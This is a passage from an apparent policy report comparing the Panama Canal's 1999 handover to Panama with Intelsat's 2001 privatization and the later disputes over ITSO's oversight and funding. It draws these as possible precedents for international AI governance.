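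American troops invaded on 20 December 1989, twelve days before the change of administrator was due. The canal closed for about a day. Bush cited protecting the canal treaty as one of his reasons for invading, which made it awkward to abandon the treaty. Manfredo took over on schedule, and in 1990 the new Panamanian government proposed Gilberto Guardia, who became the first permanent Panamanian administrator.

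The fixed date helped because no step depended on an American finding that Panama was democratic or well governed. The crisis therefore did not start a new argument about whether Panama had qualified. Noriega's Panama would certainly have failed conditions like those NTIA set for ICANN.

But luck also helped the handover. The invasion put in power a government that Washington liked, and nobody knows whether Bush or his successor would have kept handing the canal over to Noriega. Maurer and Yu argue that the invasion was a catalyst rather than the ultimate cause of Panama's democracy, which they attribute to Panamanian nationalism and Noriega's own mistakes. A reviewer of their book in *The Journal of Economic History* objects that they do not consider whether democracy would have succeeded without the American presence and the canal. That omission makes it hard to say how much the orderly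 handover was due to the treaty and how much to the change of regime.

### Panama writes rules for its own successor

Everyone knew that the canal would go to the Panamanian state, but the state might treat it as a source of jobs and contracts for whichever party was in office. So before the United States left, Panama's legislature amended the constitution in 1994 to add a title on the canal, and in 1997 it passed an organic law, a statute that sets out how a public body works.

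Panama's constitution describes the canal as an inalienable part of the nation's heritage, so no government may sell it. It gives the Panama Canal Authority sole charge of running the waterway. The president chooses one of the Authority's eleven directors, who chairs the board with the rank of minister, and the legislature chooses another. The president names the other nine with the agreement of the cabinet and the legislature. These nine serve nine-year terms, and three of their seats fall vacant every three years. The board appoints the administrator for seven years, longer than the president's five-year term.

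The staggered terms partly protect the board from presidential control. Each president sees one or two rounds of vacancies, and so can replace either three or six of the nine ordinary directors. Six new directors and the chair would make a majority of the board, though the legislature would have to approve the six. The arrangement works best when successive presidents come from different parties, as they usually have in Panama.

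The Authority's money has similar protection. Its budget is separate from the national budget, although the legislature votes on it. The Authority transfers its surplus to the treasury only after paying for operations, maintenance, investment and reserves. *The role of Panama Canal in global shipping* notes that the Authority is also responsible, with other government bodies, for the rivers and lakes that feed the canal. This matters because every ship passing through the locks uses fresh water that people also drink.

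The United States also prepared for this new body. GAO's *Panama Canal Commission* reviewed proposals from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and the Commission's own board for reorganizing the agency before the transfer. At a U.S. House hearing, members and the new administrator, Alberto Alemán, discussed a package of laws meant to make the change "seamless". Congress later wrote general powers for the Commission into the act, and 1996 and 1997 amendments in the U.S. Code recognized the Panama Canal Authority as the Commission's successor.

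Alemán provided most of the continuity. Panama chose him to head the new Authority in 1998, while he was still running the American Commission, and he stayed until 2012. The Commission also cut its staff before it left. Saldarini (1999), in *Panama Canal employees jump ship*, reported that nearly 1,000 employees had accepted buyouts, which a Commission lawyer explained as an effort to "get lean and mean". This spared the Authority from having to begin with layoffs. The Congressional Research Service saw a smooth transition on 31 December 1999, as one would expect with Alemán in charge both before and after the handover at noon.

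#### The test of the expansion

The Authority's largest decision was to build a third lane of locks for bigger ships, which the constitution required it to put to a referendum. According to AJOT's *The 20th Anniversary of the Panama Canal Transfer*, more than three-quarters of voters approved the plan in 2006, after five years of preparation and over a hundred studies. The referendum gave Panamanians a direct veto over the canal's future, which ordinary internet users have never had over ICANN's.

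The choice of builder was less reassuring. Three consortiums bid in 2009, and the winner included Constructora Urbana, a company owned by the family of Alemán, then the canal's administrator. He had once held stock in it. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the company had already done millions of dollars' worth of business with the canal, and that American diplomats had described the consortium's leader, the Spanish firm Sacyr Vallehermoso, as "nearly bankrupt".

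That does not prove Alemán steered it. The consortium and its rivals all submitted sealed bids. But the legal rules that keep party politicians away from the canal do little about conflicts of interest among the people who run it. They may even make those conflicts harder to challenge, because a politician who complains can seem to want to interfere.

### Did the canal run better after 1999?

According to their book's publisher, Maurer and Yu conclude that Panama turned the canal from a public utility into a for-profit company and ran it better than the Americans had. Skeptics had doubted that a small country with a history of corruption could manage it. The accident figures partly support Maurer and Yu's conclusion.

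| Period | Transits | Official accidents | Accidents per 1,000 transits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 1998 | 9,676 | 18 | 1.9 |
| January–September 1999 | 9,471 | 19 | 2.0 |
| January–September 2000 | 9,762 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Fiscal 2001 and 2002 | 26,678 | 34 | 1.3 |
| Fiscal 2005 | 14,011 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Fiscal 2006 | 14,194 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Fiscal 2007 | 14,721 | 10 | 0.7 |

The counts for 1998 to 2000 come from the Panama Canal Authority's *Canal improves safety record* (2000), which called the first nine months under Panamanian management outstanding. That overstates the result, because a drop of three accidents from the year before could easily be chance. By fiscal year, which runs from October to September, there was no improvement at first. The canal had 28 accidents in fiscal 1999, according to Marine Link, and 29 in fiscal 2000, according to the Panama Canal Authority's *ACP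 announces forty percent reduction in accidents*. Subtracting the nine-month count from the fiscal 2000 total suggests that 13 of those 29 happened in the last three months of American control, so the total for the handover year is weak evidence about how either manager performed.

The fall after that is more convincing because it lasted. Vasquez's *Remodeling the Panama Canal* gives totals for 2001 and 2002 that were 40 percent below those of the previous two years, and the Panama Canal Authority published the later totals. Maritime Professional's *Panama Canal Authority FY 2009 Metrics* shows that the rate rose again to about 1.1 in fiscal 2008 and slightly more in 2009, still well below the level of the late 1990s.

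Nearly all these numbers come from the Authority, which had an interest in proving its critics wrong. They also cover only "official" accidents, a category that depends on a formal investigation. The Panama Canal Authority's *Canal Sets Safety Record of 172 Consecutive Days Without an Accident* (2003) compared that run with a previous best of 75 days in 1963, but both figures depend on which accidents were formally investigated as well as on how many occurred.

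Ships also got through faster. "Canal waters time", which includes the wait to enter, fell from 32.9 hours in fiscal 1999 to 26.7 in fiscal 2004, according to Marine Link, and AJOT reports 23 hours within ten years of the transfer. The Authority shares the credit with the Commission, which had begun widening the canal's narrowest stretch and buying new tugs in the 1990s, when it was an American agency with a Panamanian administrator. A review of *The Big Ditch* dates the canal's profitable new management from 1990, not 1999. If that is right, Panamanian management mattered more than Panamanian ownership, at least for the everyday running of the canal.

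Later evidence is mixed. Prospect's *After the Suez blockage, is there danger on the Panama Canal?* (2021) linked the widening of the canal to an increase in accidents. One tugboat captain fell asleep at the wheel and hit a US Coast Guard ship, the *Tampa*. The Pulitzer Center reported that an American investigator blamed exhausting work schedules. Critics of the Authority told the Center's reporter that the canal was saving about $40 an hour by not having a third crew member on a tug, while charging some ships over $1 million.

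#### Tolls and the treasury

Under American management the canal was meant only to cover its costs, and a loaded ship paid $2.57 per ton in 1998. The Panama Canal Authority began to charge what the passage was worth to shippers. The Center for Maritime Strategy says tolls have since risen faster than inflation, but it thinks little else has changed for shipping companies.

In fiscal 2026 the canal earned a record $6.6 billion, a preliminary, unaudited figure, according to La Prensa's *Canal de Panamá rompe récord de ingresos con $6,600 millones* (2026). The number of ships hardly explains this, since EFE's *Canal de Panamá ingresó US$6.600 millones durante el año fiscal 2026* (2026) counted 13,951 transits, fewer than in 2007. But those ships carried 521 million tons, just over half of it through the new locks, compared with 310 million tons in fiscal 2008. Revenue was about $12.70 per ton.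 That includes charges other than tolls, so it is not directly comparable with the $2.57 of 1998, but other charges and inflation cannot account for the whole gap.

The state's share has grown even faster. The canal paid it $980 million from 2000 to 2003, about $245 million a year, already far more than the treaty had produced. La Prensa's *Ingresos del Canal de Panamá se duplicaron en 10 años* (2026) reported that revenue doubled over the previous ten years while payments to the state rose by 215 percent. For fiscal 2026 the Authority expected to pay $3,245 million, roughly half its revenue. The 2027 budget raises that to $3,608 million, according to Gómez Villegas (2026), in *Canal de Panamá aportará US$3.608 millones al Tesoro Nacional*. Ruíz, in *Canal de Panamá*, reported this as a 12.9 percent increase over the 2026 budget, which implies that the 2026 budget was slightly below the $3,245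 million the Authority later expected to pay.

### Who gained?

The Panamanian state gained most. Whether ordinary Panamanians gained as much depends on how the government spends the canal's payments, which the Authority's protections no longer cover once they reach the treasury. La Prensa's *70% de los aportes del Canal van a una caja común* (2026) reported that 70 percent of the payments go into the government's general fund, where they mix with tax revenue, so citizens can find out how much the canal paid but not what that money bought.

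The United States lost control of the canal but kept most of the service. Mark Falcoff of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Air & Space Magazine that the gamble had "paid off brilliantly", because the country avoided keeping a large garrison in Panama and paying to modernize the canal. He has a point about the money. Panama paid for the expansion, mainly out of tolls from foreign shippers, and it was the kind of project that the treaty had allowed the United States to build.

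Shipping companies got a safer and faster canal with room for larger ships, and they pay a good deal more for it. Their bargaining position is weakest when water is short. During the drought of 2022–24 traffic slowed and fees rose sharply, according to Americas Quarterly's *Q&A* with the then administrator, Ricaurte Vásquez, published after President Trump had started to talk of taking the canal back. Daily transits fell as low as 22, from a normal 36. The Authority can charge more for each place in the queue during a drought, so its income suffers less than its customers do. Those customers, led by the United States, China and Japan, have no seat on the board and no vote in a Panamanian referendum, though the United States ran the canal before 1999.

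## How did Intelsat become a private company?

Intelsat's largest customers were the telecommunications operators that member states had named as Signatories. Unlike the Panama Canal's largest customers, who have no vote on how the Authority runs the canal, these operators owned the organization and controlled its budget. The members twice changed who held power over the network, first in 1973, when the United States gave up its majority of the votes, and again in 2001, when the operators exchanged their investments for shares in a company.

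### Why the United States wanted partners

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites. Hadshar (2025) traces this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* to propose Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

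AT&T was the obvious company to build a satellite system, since it handled nearly all international telephone calls from the United States and already had plans for its own. But it was working on satellites at medium altitude, which meant launching more of them and building expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries, which the government hoped to win over from the Soviet Union. The Defense Department preferred satellites in a higher orbit that stay above the same point on the earth, because troops could then use simple, portable ground stations.

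In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress settled on a private company with a public mission, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. Half its shares went to telecommunications carriers and half to the general public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its mandate was to set up a global system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978). COMSAT ordered the first satellite before any other country had agreed to take part. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

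### A majority for the United States

The negotiators produced two linked agreements in August 1964. Governments signed the first, and the Signatories signed the second, which dealt mainly with money and contracts. Both appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each Signatory had a quota, which set the percentage it paid of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of the satellites and its share of the votes on the governing committee.

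Forecasts of international telephone traffic determined the quotas. Domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometers counted too, which increased the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Hadshar puts that share at 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The list attached to the agreement gives 61.0, which must be correct because the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. Later members could hold at most 17 percent between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent. If it had started at 60.1, newcomers could have pushed it just below half.

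The United States could not make fourteen kinds of decision with its votes alone. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users and the fee that COMSAT received as manager of the system. Each needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans.

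The Europeans could delay some of these decisions but not block them forever. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on the satellites, budget, contracts or launches for the first global network, the threshold fell to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies had between them. Britain, with 8.4, could not quite supply the extra votes alone. The threshold for COMSAT's fee never fell, which helped protect the other members from a company that cast the American votes, owned most of the system and managed it for everyone else. According to Hadshar, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

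### The clause that forced a second negotiation

The 1964 terms were temporary. Article IX required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements no later than 1 January 1969, in a report "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene an international conference. The new arrangements had to protect existing investments, remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and let all the parties contribute to general policy. The last condition was hard to reconcile with the committee's membership rule, which gave a small country a seat only if it could combine with others to reach 1.5 percent of the votes.

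According to Hadshar, both sides accepted this because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The United States got control during the years when the members would choose the type of satellite, and the Europeans got a promise that they could renegotiate when they were stronger. American negotiators understood that they were trading later influence for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

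The clause required the parties to negotiate but not to agree. The interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so if the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority. The conference opened in February 1969, and the parties aimed to finish by January 1970. Progress came after Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, and the new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

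The United States probably gave way as much because it needed other countries' cooperation as because of the clause. A global network was useless without ground stations in other countries, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each state one vote. The 1964 promise mattered because it set a date and a minimum standard for the talks, and because breaking it would have offended governments whose help the United States still needed.

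### From one state to many

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) moved control of the network from one dominant member to the membership as a whole.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of an operator's share | Fixed quota, from forecast traffic | Percentage of actual use |
| American vote | 61 percent, with a floor of about 50.6 | At most 40 percent |
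| Major decisions | The largest member's vote plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all the governors but three |
| Representation of small states | A committee seat for 1.5 percent, alone or combined | One vote per state in an Assembly of Parties |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then the organization's own staff |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

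A Board of Governors of just over twenty members ran the network. The governors represented the larger investors and groups of smaller ones, and their votes depended on how much their operators used the satellites. If one governor's share exceeded 40 percent, the others divided the excess equally. With 40 percent the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but it would lose if all but three governors opposed it, however many votes it had.

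Each state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which could amend the treaty and confirm the appointment of the Director General but could only make recommendations on general policy. The operators that paid for the satellites therefore kept most of the power over them. The renegotiation spread that power among the operators but gave little of it to the states that used the network least.

COMSAT stayed on as Intelsat's manager under a six-year contract that ended in 1979. A Director General responsible to the board had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT's work for the rest of the contract, so the old manager worked for the new one for about two years. In Panama, the future managers worked under the old ones, because Panamanians joined an American agency and rose within it.

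### What undermined the organization

The founders had wanted a single global system, and the definitive agreement kept some protection for it. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. But the Assembly could only make recommendations, so the member could go ahead even if it objected. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones, including Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East, followed in the 1980s.

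The United States also changed its position, and by the mid-1980s it was encouraging private companies to compete with the organization it had founded, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004). One of them, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988 to build a global network. In the 1990s fiber-optic cables took over Intelsat's original business, telephone calls between fixed points, and Intelsat turned to other services and to regions that cables didn't reach.

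Competition was especially damaging to Intelsat because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. This rule helped poorer countries with little traffic. But when cables and rival satellites forced prices down on the busiest routes, Intelsat had to lower them even for countries with no alternative, which it could otherwise have charged far more. Hadshar argues that developed countries lost interest in supporting this system. The United States had a further reason to do so after the Cold War, when it no longer needed satellites to compete with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of developing countries.

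By the mid-1990s competitors were arguing that the market could not be fair until Intelsat became an ordinary company. As a treaty organization it was immune from lawsuits, and many of the countries it served did not tax it. The competitors had an obvious interest in making this argument, and Intelsat, unlike them, had to charge equal prices and serve every part of the world. But the complaint about immunity was reasonable once there were private companies that Intelsat could harm.

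Intelsat's managers supported privatization because they wanted more freedom. They told GAO's investigators that decisions took too long in an intergovernmental organization, and the treaty makes this easy to believe. The Assembly normally met only once every two years, and members needed its authorization to use the satellites for certain specialized services. Competitors also supported privatization, because they wanted Intelsat to lose its privileges.

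### New Skies and the ORBIT Act

The members first tried out the company form on part of the fleet, transferring some satellites in 1998 to New Skies Satellites, a new company in the Netherlands. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004), an opinion piece, describes this spin-off as a "trial balloon" that largely followed the preferences of members outside the United States. GAO dates the transfer later, to about a year before the 2001 conversion. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would privatize the rest.

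In March 2000 the US Congress tried to decide what kind of company Intelsat would become. It could not give orders to an international organization, so it used its control over access to the American market. The *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite services in the United States, to judge whether the privatization would harm competition there. If so, the FCC had to restrict or refuse permission for services beyond Intelsat's core business. Until Intelsat became a private company, it could not offer additional services, and the US government would oppose its requests for new positions in orbit to provide them.

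Congress also specified much of the company's structure. Intelsat's successor had to give up immunity and other privileges. It had to incorporate in a country with effective competition law and an open satellite market, and most of its directors had to have no position with a former Signatory. It also had to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) large enough to reduce the former Signatories' ownership substantially. A spin-off such as New Skies could not share officers or employees with Intelsat, and could not merge with it until eleven years after the conversion.

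The act therefore dealt with a problem that privatization alone would not have solved. The operators that owned Intelsat also bought satellite capacity for their own countries, and as shareholders they would still have a reason to buy from Intelsat instead of its competitors. The European Commission objected in August 2000 that the act might conflict with American trade commitments. No formal dispute followed, because Intelsat met the conditions and the FCC did not have to exclude it.

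People disagree about how much the act achieved. Satellite Today's *Shark Attack in Space* (2003), another opinion piece, argues that once the main shareholders had committed themselves to privatization, investors and stock exchange rules would have produced a competitive company anyway. Intelsat announced its decision the year before Congress passed the act, which lends some support to this argument. GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six scholars and attorneys, and few of them credited the act with opening foreign markets. Most credited trade agreements and the worldwide trend toward private telephone companies.

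But these interviews were about access to markets, only one part of what the act covered. Congress seems to have influenced the rules on directors and the promise of an IPO, because Intelsat needed American licenses and the FCC checked both before granting them. The act probably had more influence on the company's form than on the decision to create it.

#### A deadline that kept moving

Intelsat's conversion to a private company was due by 1 April 2001, and its IPO about six months later. Congress and the FCC repeatedly extended the IPO deadline, partly because market conditions were poor.

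| Congress acted | IPO due | Latest date the FCC could allow |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | About 1 October 2001 | 31 December 2002 |
| October 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 30 June 2004 |
| May 2004 | 30 June 2005 | 31 December 2005 |

Congress first extended Intelsat's IPO deadline in *Public Law 107-233* (2002), which only replaced two dates. Intelsat registered for an IPO in March 2004 and withdrew in late May, after Congress had extended the deadline again. In August its board approved a sale to four private investors instead. The extensions resemble those the Commerce Department repeatedly gave ICANN, but Intelsat also had a strong practical argument for delay, because a forced sale of shares in a falling market would have hurt all its owners.

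### The exchange of July 2001

In November 2000 all 144 member governments voted for the conversion, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000). They set the date for 18 July 2001 to give some members time to get legislative approval. That was three and a half months later than Congress had demanded, but in May 2001 the FCC found the plan consistent with the act.

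On the agreed day the organization transferred nearly all its assets, debts and operations to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda, and its subsidiaries. Signatories received shares in proportion to their investments and together owned 86.1 percent of the company. The remaining 13.9 percent went to non-Signatory investors in the organization, such as Cable and Wireless.

The orbital slots had to be handled separately. A slot is a position above the equator and the right to use certain radio frequencies there, and governments register slots internationally so that satellites don't interfere with one another. Under the treaty, Intelsat's Board of Governors had decided how to notify the international authorities of the frequencies it used. A private company had to apply through a national regulator, so Intelsat's American subsidiary obtained licenses from the FCC. The FCC (2003) reported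 to Congress that it had since been reviewing the subsidiary's requests to modify those licenses.

The United States had lost its majority in Intelsat in 1973, but privatization made it the regulator of much of the network. In terms of the accountability test, the other member governments lost their votes on who ran Intelsat, while the United States gained the power to refuse the company a license. American control was narrower than before, because the FCC could not choose the company's directors or direct its investments, but the United States no longer had to persuade allies before using its power.

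### What one operator received

Britain's stake shows how the ownership changed. In 1964 the British Postmaster General, whose telephone service later became British Telecom (BT), took a quota of 8.4 percent, or $16.8 million of the estimated cost. Under the 1973 terms, the stake was based on BT's share of total use. By July 2001 the stake was 3.8 percent, and BT received the same percentage of the new company.

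Intelsat's *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 2003* (2003) lists 166,666,755 issued shares, so BT's portion was about 6.3 million. Shareholders received $18.75 per share when the private investors completed their purchase in January 2005, according to AIB's *Intelsat announces completion of acquisition by Zeus Holdings Limited*. BT kept its whole stake until at least May 2004, and if it still held the shares at the sale, it was entitled to almost $119 million. The difference between that and $16.8 million was not all profit, since operators contributed more capital over the years and received repayments and compensation for the use of their capital.

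The conversion also ended the link between how much an operator used the satellites and how much of Intelsat it owned. Before 2001, an operator that used more capacity had to invest more and gained votes, and one that used less lost them. Afterwards BT had the same number of shares however much it used the satellites, and heavy use no longer gave a customer more votes. Teleglobe, the Canadian Signatory, also started with 3.8 percent but had less than 1 percent by May 2004. Intelsat's accounts show that by the end of 2002 a subsidiary had bought 6,284,635 of the company's own shares for $106.8 million, about $17 each. Teleglobe originally held the same number, so these were almost certainly its shares.

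COMSAT had the largest stake, 21.8 percent, or about 36.3 million shares, worth roughly $680 million at the 2005 price. Lockheed Martin, an American defense company, had bought COMSAT by then, so it stood to receive this money. Congress had created COMSAT as a private company, so the US Treasury had no claim to the money. In countries where the operator was state-owned, the gains could go to the public instead of private shareholders.

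### Inmarsat and Eutelsat

Two other satellite organizations privatized at about the same time. Inmarsat, which provided communications for ships, became a company in 1999, before the ORBIT Act passed. Eutelsat, the European regional organization, was not covered by the act and became a company in July 2001. This is further evidence that competition would have pushed Intelsat in the same direction without Congress. The act did cover Inmarsat, which, like Intelsat, had trouble with the requirement for a public offering. According to Satellite Today's *Inmarsat and the ORBIT Act's IPO Requirement* (2004), two private equity firms, Apax and Permira, took control of Inmarsat, and most former Signatories no longer held shares. Inmarsat asked the FCC to accept this sale, together with a stock exchange listing of its debt, in place of an IPO. It had a good argument, since the aim was to separate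 the company from its former Signatories, and selling their shares privately did that as well as selling them to the public. But only a public offering would have let ordinary investors buy shares and see regular accounts as shareholders. Like Intelsat, both organizations left a small treaty body to oversee the new company.

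## What became of Intelsat's public duties under private owners?

The treaty body that Intelsat's members left behind, renamed the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), had to make sure that the new company kept serving countries a purely commercial operator might drop. ITSO now has 149 member states. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the three "Core Principles" it supervises. Intelsat must maintain global coverage, so that any country can connect with any other. It must serve its "lifeline" customers, the operators in poor or thinly connected countries that relied on its satellites. It must give customers access to its system without discrimination.

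The treaty lets Intelsat carry out its public duties "on a commercial basis". The company no longer had to charge every country the same rate, so the promise to poorer countries depended on a few legal tools.

### The tools for keeping the promise

The main tool was the Public Services Agreement, a contract between ITSO and Intelsat. In it, Intelsat acknowledged that carrying out its public duties was the legal "consideration" (what it gave in exchange) for the satellites and other assets it received. Intelsat had to send ITSO enough information to show that it was keeping the Core Principles, and pay ITSO's running costs.

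According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), a paper for a working group of member states, Conny Kullman signed the contract both for ITSO, in the last moments of his term as Director General, and for Intelsat, as its chief executive. Governments had already settled the text, so he was not negotiating for both sides. But they do not seem to have expected the two bodies to become opponents. The contract contains no financial penalties. It secured ITSO's income for twelve years, after which the two sides had to negotiate a budget "in good faith". Disputes go to arbitration, and ITSO received a $500,000 contingency fund to pay for it, which Intelsat was required to top up only once.

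The lifeline contracts gave customers some protection. An eligible operator could renew the capacity it already leased, for up to twelve years, at no more than it had paid when Intelsat became a company. ITSO reviewed appeals from operators seeking to qualify and helped customers in disputes. Competition was already pushing prices down, so the price ceiling mattered most to countries with no other supplier.

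The member states also kept an interest in Intelsat's orbital slots, which ITSO calls the "Common Heritage". To secure these slots, the states had let Intelsat's satellites take priority over their own national and regional systems. The United States and Britain registered the slots internationally and licensed the company to use them. ITSO could ask the two governments to attach conditions to the licenses, but it could not grant or withdraw a license.

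### The owners and the money

The private equity firms Apax, Apollo, Madison Dearborn and Permira bought Intelsat in January 2005. They borrowed most of the price, and Intelsat became responsible for the debt. In 2006 Intelsat borrowed again to buy PanAmSat, its private rival since the 1980s, for about $3.2 billion. By the time the four firms sold Intelsat, it owed more than $11 billion.

| Date | Event | Sum | Who received it |
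|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Four private equity firms buy Intelsat | About $3 billion | The former Signatories and other shareholders |
| February 2008 | Investors led by BC Partners, another private equity firm, buy it | About $5 billion, with the debt left in the company | The four firms and their co-investors |
| 2020–2023 | Intelsat clears part of its C-band spectrum in the United States | Up to $4.87 billion | Intelsat |
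| February 2022 | Intelsat leaves bankruptcy | Creditors give up about half of almost $15 billion in debt | The creditors receive nearly all the shares |
| July 2025 | SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, buys Intelsat | $3.1 billion in cash, plus rights to possible later payments | Intelsat's shareholders, mainly former creditors |

The Public Services Agreement binds successors, so it survived each sale. But ITSO had no vote on who bought the company, and the agreement did not limit how much the owners could borrow. Heavy debt leaves a company with less money to replace satellites on unprofitable routes, and may bankrupt it.

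In March 2007 ITSO's Assembly of Parties amended the treaty to cover cases in which Intelsat gave up a slot, misused it or went bankrupt. Under the amendment, the United States and Britain could license such a slot only to an operator that had signed a public services agreement. The amendment needed approval from enough member states, and the last two approvals, from Nepal and Sri Lanka, did not come until 2016. It came into force in January 2017, almost ten years after the vote.

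ITSO also asked the FCC, the US regulator, to link Intelsat's licenses to the Core Principles and to bind any successor to them. It wanted Intelsat to pledge some of its satellites, or provide another guarantee, to fund the service after a bankruptcy. In 2008, the year of the second sale, the FCC made it a condition of the licenses that Intelsat remain a party to the Public Services Agreement, and required any successor to accept the same duties. But ITSO did not get the guarantee, and in 2025 the working group was still calling for better protection against bankruptcy.

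### How the company stopped paying its supervisor

ITSO's funding rose from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million in 2019, according to *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), a report by its Director General. The money for the first twelve years came from a fund that Intelsat's members set up at the conversion, and two three-year agreements with the company followed. In July 2019, Intelsat sharply cut the funding without ITSO's agreement.

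Almost all the evidence about this dispute comes from ITSO, which had an interest in its own budget. Intelsat had a case too. The treaty's drafters had meant ITSO's supervision to be temporary, and its cost kept rising even though the price protection in the lifeline contracts was due to last only twelve years. Intelsat could have used these arguments to ask the member states to close ITSO or reduce its tasks, but the contract did not let the company end the supervision itself.

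ITSO began arbitration in late 2019, asking for money and for the information it needed to check Intelsat's performance. In 2006 Intelsat had agreed to report on its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service, but had since stopped supplying some of this information. The arbitration used up the whole contingency fund.

On 13 May 2020 Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in the United States, which suspended the arbitration. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported that month that ITSO had asked the bankruptcy court to let the arbitration proceed. ITSO never obtained a final award, only a series of short-term settlements. In its report, ITSO describes the money in this period as "intermittent and uncertain".

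At an emergency meeting in August 2020, the Assembly asked the United States and Britain to try to keep Intelsat bound by a public services agreement after the bankruptcy. It also wanted their approval to make any new agreement conditional on ITSO being paid what it was owed. Intelsat remained bound, but ITSO's debts remained after the bankruptcy. Some member states had contributed about $111,000 to keep ITSO going in 2021 and 2022, expecting Intelsat to repay them. By February 2026 they had not recovered the money.

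#### Could Intelsat have escaped its promise?

Intelsat argued that the Public Services Agreement was an "executory" contract, meaning that both sides still had duties to perform. American bankruptcy law lets a company reject such contracts. If the court had agreed, Intelsat could have stopped funding ITSO and, on its own reading, dropped its public duties. The court never decided the question.

ITSO's working group collected the arguments against this. The contract has no clause that lets Intelsat end it. It differs from an ordinary commercial contract because governments wrote it and it carries out a treaty. ITSO owes Intelsat nothing under it. In a later legal analysis, ITSO (2026) added that a breach by Intelsat would not excuse ITSO from its duties, as it usually would under an executory contract.

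The last two arguments may not give ITSO the protection it needs. Even if a contract falls outside the rules on executory contracts because only the bankrupt company still has duties under it, the other side often ends up with an ordinary claim for damages, which it may recover only in part. The condition in the FCC licenses was probably better protection, because Intelsat could not run its business without the licenses, whatever happened to the contract. A country in Africa that depended on the promise was therefore relying largely on an American regulator to enforce it.

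### The C-band payments

Satellite companies use the C-band, a range of radio frequencies, partly to deliver television programs to American broadcasters and cable companies. In 2020 the FCC decided to move satellite services out of part of it and auction the space to mobile phone companies. The auction winners had to pay the satellite companies' moving costs, plus a bonus of up to $9.7 billion in total if the companies moved early. Intelsat's share of the bonus was the largest, at $4.87 billion, and it met both deadlines, in 2021 and 2023. By the 2023 deadline, its former creditors owned the company.

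SES argued that Intelsat owed it part of the money. In July 2020 it filed claims alleging that Intelsat had repudiated a consortium agreement (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Intelsat S.A. and Intelsat US LLC*). ITSO's member states had no similar agreement to rely on, and neither they nor ITSO received a share.

It is not obvious that they should have, because the payments were for using frequencies over the United States, which the American government regulates, and much of Intelsat's American television business had come with its purchase of PanAmSat, not from the old treaty organization. But the public promise cost the company little by comparison. The budget ITSO's members approved for fiscal year 2026 was $1.355 million, less than 0.03 percent of Intelsat's C-band payments.

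Even so, Intelsat would not pay the full amount. On 3 July 2025 it agreed to give ITSO $999,000 for the year, which was $356,000 short. It insisted on monthly installments and then missed the first. ITSO's *AP-41 WG Meeting 5 Final Report* (2025) says that ITSO had to postpone paying its staff. Two weeks after the agreement, Intelsat's shareholders completed the sale of the company to SES for $3.1 billion.

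### What changed when SES bought the company

SES announced the purchase in April 2024. During the FCC's review, ITSO told the regulator that the deal seemed likely to help Intelsat keep the Core Principles, but that ITSO needed a better source of funding. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale and confirmed, as ITSO had wanted, that the Public Services Agreement and the license conditions remained in force. In October, ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) noted that Britain still had to give a similar assurance for the slots it oversees.

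ITSO obtained the money through negotiation. On 8 December 2025, its new Director General, Renata Brazil-David, signed an agreement with SES for $1.2 million a year, paid quarterly, until the end of fiscal year 2028. This replaced the July agreement, which SES could have held ITSO to. The new amount is still below the approved budget and does not rise with inflation. It does not repay the member states or refill the contingency fund, so ITSO has no money set aside for another arbitration.

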